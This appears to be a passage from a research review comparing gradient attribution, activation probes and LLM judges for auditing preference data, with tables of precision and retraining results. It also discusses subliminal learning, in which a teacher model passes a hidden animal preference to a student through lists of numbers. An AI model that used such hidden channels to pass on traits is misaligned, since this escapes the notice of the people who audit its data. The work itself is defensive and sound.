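The task closest to auditing preference data is finding fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. Jiao and colleagues compared the attribution methods with WildGuard and other language models trained as safety classifiers. They measured average precision, where 1 is perfect and a random ranking would score below 0.01. In a harder version, they added safe examples, mostly refusals of harmful requests, that resemble the unsafe ones.

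| Method | Without lookalikes | With lookalikes |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, reading the text | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Activation similarity, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| LESS, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.695 | 0.481 |
| EK-FAC, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.609 | 0.334 |

Activation similarity was nearly perfect until the lookalikes were added. It used 10 to 30 reference examples from the same collections as the unsafe data, so it may have matched on style or subject. The lookalikes hardly affected WildGuard, because it can distinguish a refusal from an answer. Preference data contains many lookalikes, since a typical safety pair has a refusal and an answer to the same request. Methods that subtract one response from the other avoid part of this problem, but DATE-LM does not test them.

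Jiao and colleagues then removed the 30 examples that each method ranked highest and retrained the models. Removing LESS's picks led to fewer harmful responses than removing WildGuard's in all nine combinations of model and dataset, even though WildGuard was better at finding unsafe examples. Paulo and colleagues found something similar with bad advice, so the examples that are easiest to recognise as bad are not necessarily the ones that change a model most.

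The size of the advantage is uncertain. On one dataset, the smallest model gave more harmful responses after removal by any of the methods than it did with nothing removed. On another, the largest model was safer after removing 30 examples chosen by LESS than after leaving out all 97 unsafe examples. Both results suggest that outcomes vary a lot between training runs, and the comparison has no control in which examples are removed at random.

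### Flaws that a reader cannot see

Gradients should most clearly outperform an LLM judge when the text contains no visible sign of the flaw. In subliminal learning, for example, a "teacher" model that names dogs as its favourite animal writes lists of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those lists starts to name dogs too. The same can happen through preference labels, according to work that Weckbecker and colleagues cite.

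The researchers tested three gradient methods on three models, with three animals for each. EK-FAC was the most reliable. For dogs in Qwen2.5-3B, training on the top-ranked 30% of the lists passed on the full preference, while training on the lowest-ranked lists left the student with a weaker preference for dogs than it had originally. EK-FAC worked less well for elephants. In OLMo 3 7B, rankings of whole lists had no clear effect for two of the three animals, and the researchers could not explain why.

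EK-FAC did better when used to rank individual tokens and exclude some of them from the loss. Even then, it was usually beaten by a method that compares teachers with different favourite animals, though an auditor will rarely have those teachers. EK-FAC also needed target answers that named the animal, so someone must already have noticed the preference.

### Choosing between internals and an LLM judge

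The direct comparisons do not have a single winner.

| Study | Flaw | Better at finding it | Better after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | Planted bias towards length or flattery | Influence functions | Not compared |
| Rosser and Lee | Risky financial advice | LLM judge | LLM judge |
| Goodfire | Pairs that reward harmful compliance | No known answers | Judge and gradients for the smallest removal, probe for the largest |
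| Jiao and colleagues | A few unsafe examples | Usually a text classifier | Gradients |

An LLM judge is usually the better choice for finding wrong labels if the flaw is visible in the text and someone can describe it. A judge can tell a refusal from an answer, check the reasoning behind a label and explain its decision to a human reviewer. The main evidence against this comes from Min and colleagues, who used older judges with instructions that did not mention the bias. The judges in the other studies, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, were also small models chosen partly for their price, so these results probably understate what a judge can do.

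Internals are more useful for finding which examples affect the model. In Paulo and colleagues' career dataset, WildGuard correctly classified every example as harmful, so its labels couldn't show which to remove first. The team used its confidence instead, which nobody had calibrated for that purpose. Influence scores could still separate the examples that did the most damage from those that did little. Gradients are also the only one of these options that has worked on subliminal data, though not reliably.

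Once built, probes are usually the cheapest method to run. Kowal and colleagues found them much faster than influence functions, and Goodfire found them cheaper than a judge. A judge has to read the dataset again for each new flaw unless one prompt covers several, whereas EK-FAC can reuse most of its computation across behaviours. Rosser and Lee found the judge the most expensive of their methods, followed by EK-FAC, but they spent more on retraining than on any of the rankings. The cost of a judge hardly matters for small datasets.

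All the methods in the table require someone to suspect the flaw, but they need different inputs. A judge needs a description in words, a probe needs responses with and without the behaviour (which another model can write), and influence functions need target examples that resemble the training data. SAEs and clustering can suggest flaws that nobody has named, but so can a language model that proposes hypotheses and tests them, as in Wang and colleagues' search for reward-model biases. The fairest comparison would use a strong language model and an SAE to look for unknown flaws in the same dataset, with the same budget. Movva and colleagues' comparison with Inverse Constitutional AI came closest to this.

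An auditor can also combine the methods. A probe could shortlist 30,000 of OLMo 2's 378,000 preference pairs for a judge to read. At the prices Goodfire reports, judging those pairs would cost about $40, instead of $500 for the full set, so the auditor could afford a stronger judge. The shortlist would still miss any pair that the probe ranked too low, so the judge would also need to read a random sample of the rest.
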